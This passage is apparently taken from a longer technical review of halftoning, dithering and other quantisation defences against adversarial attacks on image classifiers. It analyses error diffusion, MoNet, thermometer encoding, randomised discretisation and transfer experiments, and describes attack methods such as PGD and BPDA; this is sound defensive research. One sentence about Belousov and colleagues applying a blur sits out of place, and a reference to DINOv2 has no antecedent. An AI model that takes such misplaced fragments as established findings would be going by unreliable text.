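The perturbation $\delta$ appears unattenuated on the right-hand side. Error diffusion can mask it only with the second term, which has almost no effect on local averages. The weights in $h$ sum to 1, so each error inside a patch is subtracted once and added back in full through the neighbours that receive it. Only errors that cross the edge of the patch fail to cancel. With the Floyd–Steinberg weights, they can shift the average of an $8\times8$ patch by at most 0.15, and of a $100\times100$ patch by at most 0.0125. These bounds assume that all the errors along the edge have the least favourable sign.

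The argument needs the errors to stay small. Krahmer and Lupoli show that they do if, on a scale where black is −1 and white is 1, the absolute values of the filter weights and the largest input value add up to no more than 2. The Floyd–Steinberg weights add up to 1 and the input never exceeds 1, so the filter just meets this condition. The errors therefore never exceed 1 on that scale, or 0.5 on the usual one. Krahmer and Lupoli state the condition for one-dimensional signals, but it carries over directly to images because the error a pixel receives is still a weighted average of earlier errors.

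A good halftoning method preserves smooth perturbations, because it has to reproduce the gentle shading of any picture and a smooth perturbation only changes that shading slightly. Rounding can erase a smooth perturbation only because it erases gentle shading in general.

This seems to conflict with Belousov and colleagues' explanation that dithering is particularly disruptive to the "locally coherent perturbation patterns" on which gradient-based attacks rely. If "locally coherent" means that neighbouring pixels change in the same direction, error diffusion preserves these patterns better than any others. The explanation could still be right for patterns that are coherent in some other way, such as a fine texture that repeats from pixel to pixel.

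Lo and Patel support their claim by comparing features, the numbers that the network's last convolutional layer computes from an image. They measured how much these differed between clean images and transformed adversarial ones. The difference was largest for the undefended network, small for halftoning and smallest for 1-bit rounding. By this measure, rounding suppressed the perturbation more than halftoning did. The comparison is loose because each defence had a separately trained network, and the networks' features may differ in scale.

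### Dots can move a long way

The second term in the identity can be large at individual pixels. In the row of 20, raising every value from 0.45 to 0.50 adds a net one white dot, but it also rearranges the others. The first nine outputs stay the same, while the last eleven all change, six to white and five to black. In the 2-norm, a perturbation of 0.22 becomes a difference of 3.3 between the two halftones, whereas rounding produced no difference from the same perturbation.

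A small change to one pixel can rearrange the output. In the original row, the tenth pixel reaches exactly 0.50 and becomes black. If the first pixel starts at 0.451 instead of 0.45, the tenth reaches 0.501 and becomes white, and the eleventh becomes black instead of white. After that the two rows agree again. One-dimensional error diffusion passes each pixel's whole error to the next, so the white dot gained at the tenth pixel is lost at the eleventh.

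Floyd–Steinberg dithering splits each pixel's error among four neighbours, and a change in the output is not cancelled as neatly. Suppose a pixel's value after incoming errors is 0.501, and a perturbation lowers it to 0.499. The output changes from white to black, and the error it passes on changes from −0.499 to 0.499. The pixel to the right receives about 0.44 more, the one below 0.31 more, and the two diagonal ones 0.19 and 0.06 more. A perturbation of 0.002, about half a grey level, has changed the right-hand neighbour's value by about 14 times a budget of 8/255. If any of these four pixels flips, it also passes on a changed error. The disturbance can spread to the right and down through the image, although the averages stay within the limits set by the identity.

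The effect of the rearrangement on a classifier depends on what the classifier has learned. An oblivious attacker did not choose the new dot positions, so they are mostly noise with respect to the loss. A network trained on halftones must already tolerate changes in dot position, since two photographs of the same scene rarely give the same dots, but a network that has never seen halftones may react to the exact pattern. The rearrangement also makes the result of each small step hard to predict for an attacker who knows about the dithering, which Lo and Patel expect to weaken BPDA.

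### Fine-grained perturbations

A smooth shift is the easiest case for an attacker, but real attacks such as PGD choose a sign for each value and often produce very fine-grained perturbations. To analyse these, engineers replace the threshold with a linear model and follow each spatial frequency separately.

The simplest version treats the threshold as a source of random noise unrelated to the picture. Kite, Evans and colleagues (1997), in *Digital Halftoning as 2-D Delta-Sigma Modulation*, write this as

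$$Y=X+(1-H)\,N ,$$

where $X$, $Y$ and $N$ are the frequency representations of the picture, the halftone and the noise, and $H$ is that of the filter $h$. The picture passes through unchanged at every frequency. The factor $1-H$ is zero for a completely flat pattern and grows for finer ones, which moves the noise towards high frequencies. Engineers call this noise shaping.

The noise is not in fact unrelated to the picture. Knox had found in 1992 that the rounding error is almost linearly correlated with the input. Kite and colleagues therefore model the threshold as an amplifier with a fixed gain $G$, followed by unrelated noise. The picture then passes through with a frequency-dependent factor of

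$$\frac{G}{1+(G-1)H}.$$

They estimated $G$ by halftoning four test photographs and fitting a straight line to the recorded errors. For the Floyd–Steinberg filter it came out between 2.00 and 2.11. For the larger Jarvis, Judice and Ninke filter it ranged from 3.7 to 5.2. The noise behaved as if the gain were 1, whatever the fitted value, so its factor remains $1-H$. (The formula that the paper prints for the Floyd–Steinberg noise factor is $H$ itself, which seems to be a slip.)

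With $G=2$ and the Floyd–Steinberg weights, the model gives the following factors for four simple perturbations.

| Pattern of the perturbation | Factor for the perturbation | Factor for the noise |
|---|---|---|
| The same shift everywhere | 1 | 0 |
| Alternate rows up and down | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| Alternate columns up and down | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| Checkerboard | 4 | 1.5 |

By this calculation, error diffusion amplifies fine-grained perturbations. A checkerboard of 8/255 would come out with a strength of about 32/255, among much stronger noise. It could not be detected from any single pixel, but a network that combined many pixels with the right signs could still respond to it. The same sharpening also strengthens the picture's own edges and texture, so the perturbation keeps its strength relative to the picture at each frequency, and the amplification helps the attacker less than it may seem to.

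Kite and colleagues checked the model by applying its amplification, but not its noise, to an original photograph. The result was about as sharp as the real halftone, and subtracting one from the other left mostly noise. Kite, Evans and Bovik (2000), in *Modeling and Quality Assessment of Halftoning by Error Diffusion*, report three independent confirmations of the linear model. But these checks concern the visible content of photographs, and the gain is an average over a whole picture, so the model is best read as a prediction of the average response. In a flat area where the dots have settled into a regular texture, a tiny perturbation may have no effect unless it is strong enough to break the texture, in which case the effect may be large.

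*Threshold modulation in error diffusion* (Knox and Eschbach, 1993) leads to the same conclusion by a different route. It proves that varying the threshold across the image has exactly the same effect as keeping it fixed and adding a high-pass-filtered version of the variation to the image. The filter depends only on the diffusion weights. Conversely, a fine-grained perturbation acts like a small variation in the threshold. For the Floyd–Steinberg weights, a checkerboard of 8/255 is equivalent to setting the threshold to 0.479 on the squares that the attacker made lighter and 0.521 on the others, instead of 0.5 everywhere. The number of white dots hardly changes, but they fall slightly more often on the lighter squares, so the perturbation survives in their placement.

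Using more levels weakens the noise and makes the perturbation easier to detect. In a flat area, the noise has a standard deviation of at most half a step, which is 0.5 with two levels, 0.25 with three and 0.026 with 20. Belousov and colleagues use a perturbation budget of 3/255, or about 0.012, so the noise can be over 40 times as strong as the perturbation at two levels but only about twice as strong at 20. This agrees with their observation that too many levels let the perturbation survive. In the linear model, however, the perturbation gets through at every number of levels, and only the amount of noise covering it changes.

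### How much information random dithering leaves

Random dithering allows a more exact answer, because its outputs have known probabilities. With one bit, a pixel of value $x$ turns white with probability $x$, independently of all the others. A perturbation that raises a mid-grey value by $\epsilon$ changes this probability from 0.5 to $0.5+\epsilon$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how much evidence an observation gives, on average, for telling two sets of probabilities apart. Here it is

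$$D=-\tfrac12\ln(1-4\epsilon^2)\approx2\epsilon^2 .$$

When a value $x$ is perturbed by $\epsilon$, the divergence is about $\epsilon^2/(2x(1-x))$ nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). It is smallest at mid-grey, the best case for the defender, and nearly three times larger at a value of 0.1. A perturbation of 8/255 to one mid-grey value gives only about 0.002 nats, but the divergences of independent values add. Over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, the total is about 6 nats if every value starts at mid-grey, the attacker moves each by the full budget, and each colour channel gets its own random thresholds.

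Suppose an ideal observer knows both the original and the perturbed picture, and sees one random halftone made from one of them. With 6 nats, the observer would correctly guess which picture it came from about 96% of the time, so the random noise obscures the perturbation without erasing it. Larger pictures retain more, with a total of nearly 300 nats at $224\times224$ pixels, a common input size for ImageNet models.

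A small divergence would protect any classifier, because no classifier can react to a difference that its input does not contain. *Defending against Whitebox Adversarial Attacks via Randomized Discretization* (Zhang and Liang, 2019) bases a guarantee on this, but the guarantee requires a divergence below half a nat, even for a classifier that is always right on clean images. One-bit random dithering of a mid-grey CIFAR-10 image would meet that requirement only for perturbation budgets under about 2.3/255. A large divergence means only that the perturbation is still detectable in principle, and a real classifier may not respond to it.

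This method gives no useful number for rounding or ordinary Floyd–Steinberg dithering because neither involves chance. If the clean and perturbed images produce the same output, quantisation has removed the perturbation. Otherwise, an observer who knows both images can always tell which one produced a given output, even if the outputs differ by only one pixel.

Random and Floyd–Steinberg dithering add the same amount of noise to a flat area but distribute it differently across spatial frequencies. If the area has a value of 0.45, any black-and-white pattern with the right average has a mean squared error of $0.45\times0.55$, or about 0.25, wherever its dots are. Random dithering spreads this noise equally over all frequencies, so the average of an $8\times8$ patch varies with a standard deviation of about 0.062, twice the size of an 8/255 shift. For Floyd–Steinberg dithering, the standard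 deviation is about 0.014, less than half the shift, if the errors along the edge of the patch are evenly spread between −0.5 and 0.5 and unrelated to each other. Regular dot textures will break that assumption in places. But noise shaping clearly has a disadvantage for a defender, because it removes low-frequency noise that could have hidden a smooth perturbation.

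## Which earlier defences used halftoning or another non-linear quantiser?

Halftoning came into this field from camera hardware. In 2017, Kodge, Chaudhary and Sharad presented an image sensor that does its halftoning on the pixel itself. They designed it to save power, not to defend against adversarial images. A sensor that outputs 1 bit per pixel produces an eighth as much data as the usual 8-bit sensor.

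Such a sensor would still make a digital attack harder. The attacks described so far change a full-precision image before the defender quantises it. If the camera never produces one, the attacker has to alter the scene in front of the lens or flip dots in the finished halftone, and each flip is a large change because it switches a pixel between black and white. The later defences lack this advantage because they run in software on ordinary image files.

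Kodge also worked on *TREND* (Ravikumar and colleagues, first version August 2020), which mainly studies transfer attacks and includes halftoning as one of several input formats. *TREND* credits halftoning to the 2017 sensor paper and reports 84.44% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a ResNet-18 trained on halftones (86.99% in a later version). It advises defenders to choose models trained on halftones, 1-bit images or 2-bit images, because attacks transfer to them less often.

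### MoNet

Also at Purdue University in 2020, Ge, Chau and Li proposed MoNet, a defence that uses dithering. Ge's doctoral dissertation, *Using Randomness to Defend Against Adversarial Examples in Computer Vision*, describes its two steps. MoNet first reduces the image's colour depth with Floyd–Steinberg dithering, then encrypts the pixels with AES, a standard cipher, under a secret random key.

AES turns a block of data into another block that looks random to anyone without the key. Changing one bit of the input changes about half the bits of the output, so two nearly identical colours get unrelated codes. A classifier can classify an image encrypted this way only if it trains on images encrypted with the same key.

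The dithering probably comes first because it reduces the number of possible colours. An ordinary colour pixel can take about 16.7 million values. If every colour had its own unrelated code, the network would have rarely or never seen most of the codes in a new picture. With two levels per channel there are only eight colours, and with four levels there are 64, so each code appears often enough for the network to learn what it stands for. Plain rounding would reduce the number of colours just as well, but networks trained on halftones are more accurate than networks trained on equally coarse rounded images.

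The threat model comes from earlier work by some of the same people. In *Random Spiking and Systematic Evaluation of Defenses Against Adversarial Examples*, Ge, Chau and colleagues (2018) note that researchers had made seemingly contradictory claims about which defences work. They analyse what different attackers might know and propose a common framework for comparing defences. The dissertation uses this framework to evaluate MoNet and Random Spiking, a defence that adds controlled noise during training. According to Ge, both protect better than many existing schemes, and MoNet in particular makes adversarial images transfer much less often, with a small drop in clean accuracy. The claim about MoNet therefore mainly concerns attackers who craft their images on another model.

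### What does the key add?

If MoNet always gives the same colour the same code, its encryption is a secret one-to-one recolouring of the halftone. A perturbation then changes the encrypted image at exactly the dots it flips in the halftone. The encryption therefore cannot remove any perturbation that gets through the dithering, and any benefit from the key must come from what it hides from the attacker.

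Encrypting the halftones with a secret key has two effects. An attacker without the key cannot run the defended pipeline on their own computer, even with a copy of the network's weights. The network has also learned from unusual inputs, so it may have different weaknesses from the attacker's substitute model. This second effect could be weak. With only eight colours, the network's first layers can learn to translate the codes back into brightness, and the rest of the network then does the same job as one trained on ordinary halftones. If that happens, adversarial images made using a substitute trained on unencrypted halftones might transfer quite well. An attacker who can send images to the pipeline and see its outputs doesn't need the key either.

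*Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (2018) uses a key without quantisation, which helps to separate the effects of the two. It applies a secret random permutation to the input values before classification. A permutation loses no information and has a usable gradient, so anyone who knows the key can attack through the permutation as if it were absent, and all of the protection comes from keeping the key secret. The paper argues that an attacker without the key, and without access to the system's internal results, can neither use BPDA nor train a network to imitate the permutation. It acknowledges that such an attacker can try to guess the key by brute force.

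The same distinction applies to MoNet. If its key leaks, dithering is the only protection left, because the attacker also has the lookup table. The key also stays the same from image to image, whereas random dithering uses new draws that an attacker cannot predict even with full knowledge of the system.

MoNet's advantage over undefended models combines the effects of dithering, encryption and retraining. Measuring how much the encryption key contributes would require training networks on halftones with and without encryption, then attacking them from the same substitute models. The effects are even harder to separate in 3Mix, Ge's extension to object detection, which combines MoNet with an ensemble of detectors and test-time augmentation (running the detector on several altered copies of an image). 3Mix improved mean average precision, a standard detection score, on both adversarial and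 unaltered images. Much of the gain probably comes from the ensemble and augmentation, since these methods often improve results on unaltered images, while dithering and encryption have no obvious way of doing so.

### Who was first?

Lo and Patel write that, to the best of their knowledge, they were the first to use digital halftoning for adversarial defence. They submitted the paper on 23 January 2021 and last revised it on 24 July 2021. They mention neither *TREND* nor MoNet in it.

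| Work | Date | Use of halftoning |
|---|---|---|
| Kodge, Chaudhary and Sharad | 2017 | Saves power in an image sensor |
| Ravikumar and colleagues | August 2020 | One input format in a study of transfer, recommended to defenders |
| Ge, Chau and Li (MoNet) | 2020 | First step of a defence, before encryption |
| Lo and Patel | January 2021 | The whole preprocessing defence, with adversarial training as an addition |

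The claim is too broad, given these dates. *TREND* had recommended five months earlier that defenders use models trained on halftoned images, and MoNet had used the same Floyd–Steinberg algorithm as part of a defence. Lo and Patel do seem to have been the first to propose halftoning alone as a defence and to devote a paper to testing it, including against attackers who know about it.

*Defense Mechanism Against Adversarial Attacks Using Density-based Representation of Images* may be another early case. In it, Huang, Liao and Huang convert the input into a different representation to eliminate adversarial perturbations. They call this "input recharacterization". The title could refer to halftoning, since halftones show brightness by the density of their dots, but it could also refer to other methods.

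In 2026 Belousov and colleagues dithered the input images of models that had never been trained on halftones. They can then apply a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of three pixels and a $9\times9$ window.

### Thermometer encoding

Most other quantisation defences process each pixel independently and modify uniform rounding in some other way. Thermometer encoding, which Buckman and colleagues proposed in 2018, changes how the network receives the rounded value. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros showing which of several thresholds the value has passed. With thresholds at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, a value of 0.34 becomes three ones followed by six zeros, like mercury that has risen past the third mark on a thermometer.

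The number of ones gives the level, so the code contains exactly as much information as rounding to ten levels, but the first layer can use it more flexibly. When a network receives a brightness $x$, the first layer multiplies it by a weight, so its response is proportional to $x$. With a thermometer code, each threshold has its own weight, so the response can be any step function with steps at those thresholds. When a perturbation crosses a threshold, the size of the effect depends on the weight learned for that threshold.

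Perturbations cross thresholds as often as they do with ordinary rounding. If pixel values are evenly spread and an attacker can change each one by up to 8/255, about 56% of them are close enough to one of nine thresholds to be pushed across it. According to Zhang and Liang, Buckman and colleagues reported that their defence was robust to white-box attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but Athalye and colleagues then broke it by attacking a differentiable approximation of it.

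### Levels that fit the data

Another approach is to choose better quantisation levels. Khalid and colleagues' QuSecNets, also from 2018, trains the levels along with the rest of the network. Other methods fit the levels to the pixel values of a dataset, the way a program picks a palette for a photograph.

Fitted levels can help when pixel values form tight, well-separated groups. If every value lies within $r$ of the centre of its group, and the centres are at least $d$ apart, then rounding to the nearest centre undoes any perturbation with

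$$\epsilon<\frac d2-r .$$

MNIST, with $d=1$, comes close to this ideal.

When the groups are less tidy, the outcome depends on how many values lie near the cut-offs. Let $p(t)$ be the density of pixel values at $t$, which is 1 everywhere if the values are evenly spread. For a small budget, the share of values that the attacker can push across one of the cut-offs $t_1,\dots,t_{K-1}$ is about

$$2\epsilon\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}p(t_k).$$

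The defender therefore wants cut-offs where few pixels lie. In a photograph, for example, 60% of the values might be spread evenly between 0.1 and 0.4, and the other 40% between 0.6 and 0.9. A small perturbation can't push any value across a cut-off at 0.5, since none lies within 0.1 of it, but that cut-off alone reduces the photograph to two flat tones. To show any shading in the darker part, the defender has to add a cut-off inside it, where the density is 2. With a budget of 8/255, an attacker can push 12.5% of all values across a cut-off at 0.25, twice as many as when values are evenly spread, so the cut-offs that preserve detail in crowded parts of the brightness range are the easiest to exploit.

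Training does not necessarily avoid this problem. If the network learns its levels from clean images, the cut-offs move to wherever they help it tell classes apart, which may well be in a part of the range where many pixel values lie.

The same difficulty lies behind Chen and colleagues' argument that photographs, unlike MNIST, lack well-separated clusters. They also tried more sophisticated schemes based on the dataset's pixel values, but these still resisted strong white-box attacks poorly. Their argument covers quantisers that treat each pixel separately. It doesn't cover error diffusion, but only because a halftone also responds to perturbations far from any cut-off, which doesn't obviously help the defender.

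### Randomised discretisation

Zhang and Liang started from a more hopeful view of photographs. They plotted the colours of a single image and found that they do form clusters. Their method, randomised discretisation, therefore fits a new palette to each image, and adds noise to deal with the pixels that lie between clusters. It has three steps:

1. It picks 100 pixels at random and adds Gaussian noise to their colours.
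2. It chooses a small palette from these noisy colours, favouring colours far from those it has already chosen.
3. It adds Gaussian noise to every pixel of the image and replaces the result with the nearest palette colour.

The ImageNet experiments used a palette of five colours and noise with a standard deviation of 32 grey levels. A pixel close to a palette colour nearly always gets that colour, even if an attacker has changed it slightly. A pixel halfway between two colours gets one of them at random, and a small change to the pixel shifts the odds only slightly. The quantised image goes into an existing classifier without retraining.

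The third step is close to random dithering, since adding noise to a pixel before comparing it with a fixed cut-off has the same effect as subtracting the same noise from the cut-off. It differs in using Gaussian noise and a palette taken from the picture.

Their guarantee rests on the margin $m$, which is the probability that the classifier gives the right answer minus the probability of the likeliest wrong one. Both probabilities are over the random noise. If $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the randomised versions of the clean and the perturbed image, the perturbation can reduce the margin by at most $\sqrt{2D}$. The right answer therefore stays the most likely one whenever

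$$D<\tfrac12 m^2 ,$$

and the defender can find it by running the classifier many times and taking the most frequent answer. (The proposition as printed has this inequality the wrong way round, but the derivation just before it gives the form above.) For a classifier with a margin of 0.8, $D$ has to stay below 0.32 nats.

The remaining task is to bound $D$. With noise alone and no palette, it is at most

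$$\frac{nq\,\epsilon^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

for an image of $n$ pixels with $q$ channels and noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. Quantising the noisy image can only lower the divergence, because a fixed processing step cannot create evidence that was not in its input. But the palette itself depends on the image, so an attacker can influence it, and this adds a term of $sq\epsilon^2/(2\tau^2)$ to the bound, where $s$ is the number of sampled pixels and $\tau$ the noise on them.

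The guarantee is far too weak for large pictures such as those in ImageNet. At $299\times299$ pixels, a common size for the Inception networks that Zhang and Liang tested, the bound for noise alone is about 131 nats when the budget is one grey level. They report that the bound for randomised discretisation is about a third of that, or roughly 44 nats. Even a classifier that is always right on clean images needs a bound below 0.5 nats for the certificate to be informative. Since the bound grows with the square of the budget, it drops below 0.5 only for budgets under about 0.11 grey levels, which is a smaller change than an ordinary 8-bit image file can store. This agrees with their finding that the certificates are informative only below 0.1 grey levels.

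Quantisation reduces the divergence by two-thirds, which also suggests that the pixels in photographs cluster somewhat, but nowhere near enough for the palette to remove perturbations by itself. If nearly all pixels sat well inside a cluster, quantisation would reduce the divergence almost to nothing, as it does for the black and white areas of a digit. The result is closer to Chen and colleagues' view than the method's starting point would suggest.

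The guarantee is more useful on MNIST, where certified accuracy (the share of images for which the proof holds) was higher than the undefended network's accuracy under attack. This required first shrinking each image by max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small window and so cannot enlarge a max-norm perturbation. The printed settings do not fully explain the result. With 100 sampled pixels and noise of 0.15, the palette term alone reaches half a nat at a budget of 0.015, yet the tests cover budgets up to 0.3. The certificates may rely on a fixed black-and-white palette, which would remove this term.

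### How well did it work against attacks?

Zhang and Liang attacked a random, non-differentiable pipeline by building a smooth version of it, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the palette colours instead of the nearest one. They ran PGD on the smooth version and averaged the gradient over many random draws at every step. On MNIST at a budget of 0.1, an ordinary network kept 94.4% accuracy with the defence and 12.0% without it.

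The ImageNet tests used 1,000 images from a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks and defences, with ten PGD steps and 100 draws per step. They also included the competition's three best attacks, which had been designed without these defences in mind. The last column shows the average result for those three attacks.

| Defence | White-box PGD, budget 1/255 | Budget 2/255 | Budget 4/255 | Competition attacks, budget 8/255 |
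|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0% | 6.0% | 2.3% | – |
| Rounding to 2 bits | 20.4% | 8.7% | 3.4% | 64.0% |
| JPEG compression | 22.4% | 9.9% | 4.5% | 45.8% |
| Total variation minimisation | 25.5% | 10.2% | 4.2% | 57.7% |
| Gaussian noise | 57.3% | 29.9% | 11.4% | 68.2% |
| Randomised discretisation | 56.0% | 46.0% | 29.4% | 72.4% |

Rounding to 2 bits kept 64% accuracy against other people's attacks with perturbations of eight grey levels, better on average than the three best defences in the competition, which kept between 48% and 55%. Against an attack that allowed for the rounding, it kept only 20% at a single grey level, barely more than no defence. The two tests used different classifiers, and the one in the competition test had already been trained on adversarial images, so the attacker's knowledge doesn't explain the whole gap. The gap is still strong evidence that transferred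 attacks are a poor test of a quantiser.

Most of the protection came from the noise rather than the quantisation. At a budget of one grey level, Gaussian noise alone worked as well as randomised discretisation. When Zhang and Liang removed the noise from the smooth version, accuracy fell very low, so fitting the palette to the image gives little protection by itself. Quantisation does improve on noise alone, especially at larger budgets, with a gain of 18 points at four grey levels. Part of that gain may be because both methods used the same amount of noise, which may not have been the best amount for both. When Zhang and Liang varied the amount at a budget of one grey level, the best result with a palette was 7.4 points better than the best with noise alone.

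One of their side experiments comes close to testing random dithering. They replaced the fitted palette with eight fixed colours, whose red, green and blue values are each 64 or 192. Choosing the nearest of these colours is the same as thresholding each channel at 128, so the noisy version amounts to 1-bit random dithering with Gaussian thresholds. Its accuracy at budgets of one, two and four grey levels was 51.7%, 33.6% and 15.9%, compared with 60.3%, 48.8% and 30.5% for the fitted palette, so unevenly spaced levels helped noticeably once there was noise. They used the smooth version of the quantiser for this comparison, and a hard cut-off could give somewhat different figures.

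The white-box figures may be upper limits, because ten steps is a short attack and averaging more draws kept making it stronger, although by less each time. However, changing the loss function made little difference, and attacks computed on the smooth stand-in did about as much damage to the real version, so the stand-in seems to have been a reasonable guide. Randomised discretisation moderately reduced accuracy on clean images, from 97.1% to 88.6% in the competition test, which used only half as much noise.

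Combining the defence with adversarial training gave opposite results on the two datasets. It lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, which already withstood 92.7% of attacks at a budget of 0.3. On ImageNet, it raised an adversarially trained network's accuracy from 5.8% to 39.5% with four grey levels. Zhang and Liang suspect that the ImageNet network had more room to improve because it was much weaker to begin with.

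### A random threshold with a certificate

Levine and Feizi's splitting noise (2021) is a quantiser with a random threshold and a guarantee of a different kind. A simple version, which is the same as 1-bit random dithering, shows the reasoning. If an attacker moves a pixel value by $\delta_i$, the output changes only if the random threshold lies between the old value and the new one, which has probability $|\delta_i|$. The probability that anything changes in the whole picture is then at most

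$$\sum_i|\delta_i|=\|\delta\|_1 ,$$

the 1-norm of the perturbation. In all other cases the classifier receives exactly the same input as before. The probability of any given answer therefore changes by at most $\|\delta\|_1$, and the right answer stays ahead if $\|\delta\|_1<m/2$, where $m$ is again the margin.

Random dithering therefore has a certificate against perturbations that are small in total. Even with the largest possible margin, the certificate covers only changes that add up to at most half the range from black to white, or about 127 grey levels over the entire image. A max-norm attacker who changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 makes a total change almost 200 times this limit.

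The divergence guarantee and the 1-norm guarantee suit different attackers. For a mid-grey CIFAR-10 image under 1-bit random dithering, the divergence guarantee covers a change of up to 2.3/255 to every value, while the 1-norm guarantee covers only 0.04/255. But if the attacker changes a single mid-grey value by 0.45, only the 1-norm guarantee applies.

The 1-norm argument does not require the thresholds of different pixels to be independent, so every pixel can use the same threshold. An 8-bit image then has at most 255 different quantised versions, because all thresholds between two adjacent grey levels have the same effect. The defender can classify every version and calculate the exact average instead of estimating it from random samples. Drawing thresholds from a range wider than 0 to 1 increases the certificate in proportion, but a growing share of the thresholds then fall outside the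 picture's range and produce a blank image.

The certificate becomes much weaker if the quantiser also diffuses its errors. Suppose an attacker raises the first pixel of a row by 0.01. With independent rounding, only that pixel's output can change, with probability 0.01. With one-dimensional error diffusion and random thresholds, if that output does not change, the extra 0.01 passes through the error to the second pixel, whose output may then change, and so on along the row. Over 32 pixels, the bound on the probability of any output changing grows from 0.01 to 0.32. The Floyd–Steinberg weights also add up to 1, so they spread the extra brightness over more pixels without reducing it. The guarantee for random dithering therefore does not automatically apply to error diffusion, although the weaker bound does not show that the halftone is easier to attack.

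## Do attacks transfer less to models trained on halftones than to models trained on 1-bit or 2-bit images?

The most direct evidence comes from Ravikumar and colleagues, who trained a separate network on each kind of image and attacked every network with perturbations made on the others. Attacks transferred poorly to the networks trained on halftones, 1-bit images and 2-bit images, but the researchers do not rank halftoning above the other two in their discussion.

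The main experiment uses seven versions of ResNet-18. One takes full-precision images, five take images rounded to 8, 6, 4, 2 or 1 bits per channel, and one takes halftones. Each network serves in turn as the source, on which the attacker computes the perturbation, and as the target. Each was trained on the kind of image it later classifies, so unfamiliar dots do not cause the problem they caused for the pretrained DINOv2 model.

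The rounding step adapts one from *Discretization based Solutions for Secure Machine Learning against Adversarial Attacks* (Panda, Chakraborty and Roy, 2019), which argues that fewer allowed pixel values leave less room for adversarial images. The PGD attack takes 40 steps of 0.01 (about 2.5 grey levels) within a budget of 8/255. If the source model quantises its input, the attacker uses BPDA to get a gradient through that step. The target model then applies its own quantisation to the finished adversarial image.

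A later version of the study adds the Carlini–Wagner 2-norm attack with confidence $\kappa=30$. At $\kappa=0$, this attack stops as soon as the source network scores a wrong class above the correct one. At $\kappa=30$, it tries to raise the wrong class's raw score 30 above the correct class's, which is equivalent to odds of about $10^{13}$ to one. This larger margin makes the perturbation more likely to fool a different network too.

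### Which images count as transferred?

An adversarial image counts as transferred if both networks classify the clean image correctly and both misclassify the perturbed one. Let $N_{st}(\epsilon)$ be the number of images that transfer from source $s$ to target $t$ at budget $\epsilon$, and $N_{ss}(\epsilon)$ the number that fool the source itself. The transferability metric is

$$TM(\epsilon)=\frac{N_{st}(\epsilon)}{N_{ss}(\epsilon)} .$$

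If an attack fools the source on 900 images and 180 of those also fool the target, the metric is 0.2. A weaker attack that fools the source on 500 images and the target on 100 of those has the same metric, although it harms the defender less. This complicates comparisons between sources, but not between targets attacked from the same source, because they share a denominator.

The study counts only images that both networks classify correctly before the attack, which removes most of the effect of clean accuracy. Without any attack, the 1-bit network misclassifies about 22% of CIFAR-10 images and the full-precision network about 7%. If the study had counted every wrong answer on a perturbed image, the 1-bit network would have looked vulnerable because of mistakes that the attack didn't cause.

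The choice of test images has a smaller effect. The tests use only images that all the compared networks classify correctly (1,000 of them in the first version), so which images qualify depends largely on the weakest network. This excludes at least 10% of the images that the halftone network gets right on CIFAR-10, and at least 18% on CIFAR-100. The excluded images are probably harder than average and so easier to attack. Leaving them out should make halftoning and 2-bit rounding look slightly more resistant than they are, relative to 1-bit rounding.

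### Halftone, 1-bit and 2-bit models as targets

Ravikumar and colleagues arrange the results in a grid with a row for each source model and a column for each target model. A defender controls only the target, so they should choose the column with the lowest average. Halftone, 1-bit and 2-bit targets have low averages across the datasets, under both PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack. The size of the benefit is less clear. In the paper's example, going from full precision to 1 bit improves accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 by about 9%, which is modest given that it lowers clean accuracy by 15 points.

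Column averages also depend on which source networks are in the grid. Four of the seven networks are nearly duplicates, because rounding to 8, 6 or 4 bits hardly changes a picture. Their clean accuracies on CIFAR-10 are all within a point of the full-precision network's. Suppose attacks transferred at a rate of 60% between any two of these four and 20% between every other pair. Each of the four would then average 40% over the other six sources, while the halftone, 1-bit and 2-bit networks would average 20%. The coarse formats would look twice as resistant only because fewer networks in the grid resemble them.

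This should not much affect the comparison among the three coarse formats, but only fairly large differences between them can be distinguished from chance. With 1,000 images, a transfer rate of 20% has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points from the choice of images alone. The later version averages over five training runs, which reduces the effect of variation between networks.

A defender also cares about total accuracy under attack, which is roughly clean accuracy multiplied by the share of correct answers that the attack doesn't change. If we assume, for illustration, that an attack flips 20% of the halftone network's correct answers on CIFAR-10, its accuracy falls from 86.99% to 69.6%. The table uses the study's clean accuracies to show how many correct answers the other networks could lose and still match the halftone network.

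| Dataset | Halftone | 1-bit, for equal accuracy under attack | 2-bit, for equal accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 20% | 11.1% | 21.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 20% | 2.1% | 24.7% |
| ImageNet | 20% | 6.7% | 25.1% |

Halftoning could therefore beat 1-bit rounding in total accuracy even if attacks transferred to it almost twice as often on CIFAR-10, or nine times as often on CIFAR-100. That advantage would come from halftones being easier to recognise, not from resistance to the perturbation. The 2-bit network has slightly better clean accuracy than the halftone network, so halftoning could beat 2-bit rounding only if attacks transferred to it less often. The study groups the two as resistant, which does not show that attacks transfer less to the halftone network.

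Ravikumar and colleagues also looked at why coarse inputs help. They plotted the class a network predicts as one image is shifted in two directions, one given by the PGD attack and the other random. In most directions, the nearest change of class was further away for the 1-bit network than for the full-precision one. But rounding makes many nearby images identical, so some of that distance may come from shifts that don't change the network's input. The plots also compare only full precision with 1 bit and leave out halftones, which can change under a shift that leaves a rounded image the same.

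### Transfer in the other direction

Attacks made on the 2-bit network fool other networks much more often than attacks made on other networks fool the 2-bit one. The same is true of the 4-bit and halftone networks, but the difference is smaller.

This asymmetry is better evidence than the column averages that attacks transfer poorly to networks trained on coarse inputs. Several near-duplicate networks in the grid would raise the transfer rates among them, but would not make attacks between a 2-bit network and a full-precision one transfer more easily in one direction than in the other.

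One plausible explanation is that the networks rely on different details. A full-precision network can use faint texture that disappears at 2 bits, so an attacker may use part of the perturbation budget on changes that a 2-bit network has not learned to use. An attack on the 2-bit network has to alter features that survive rounding, such as strong edges. The full-precision network probably uses those features too, and it receives the perturbation unrounded.

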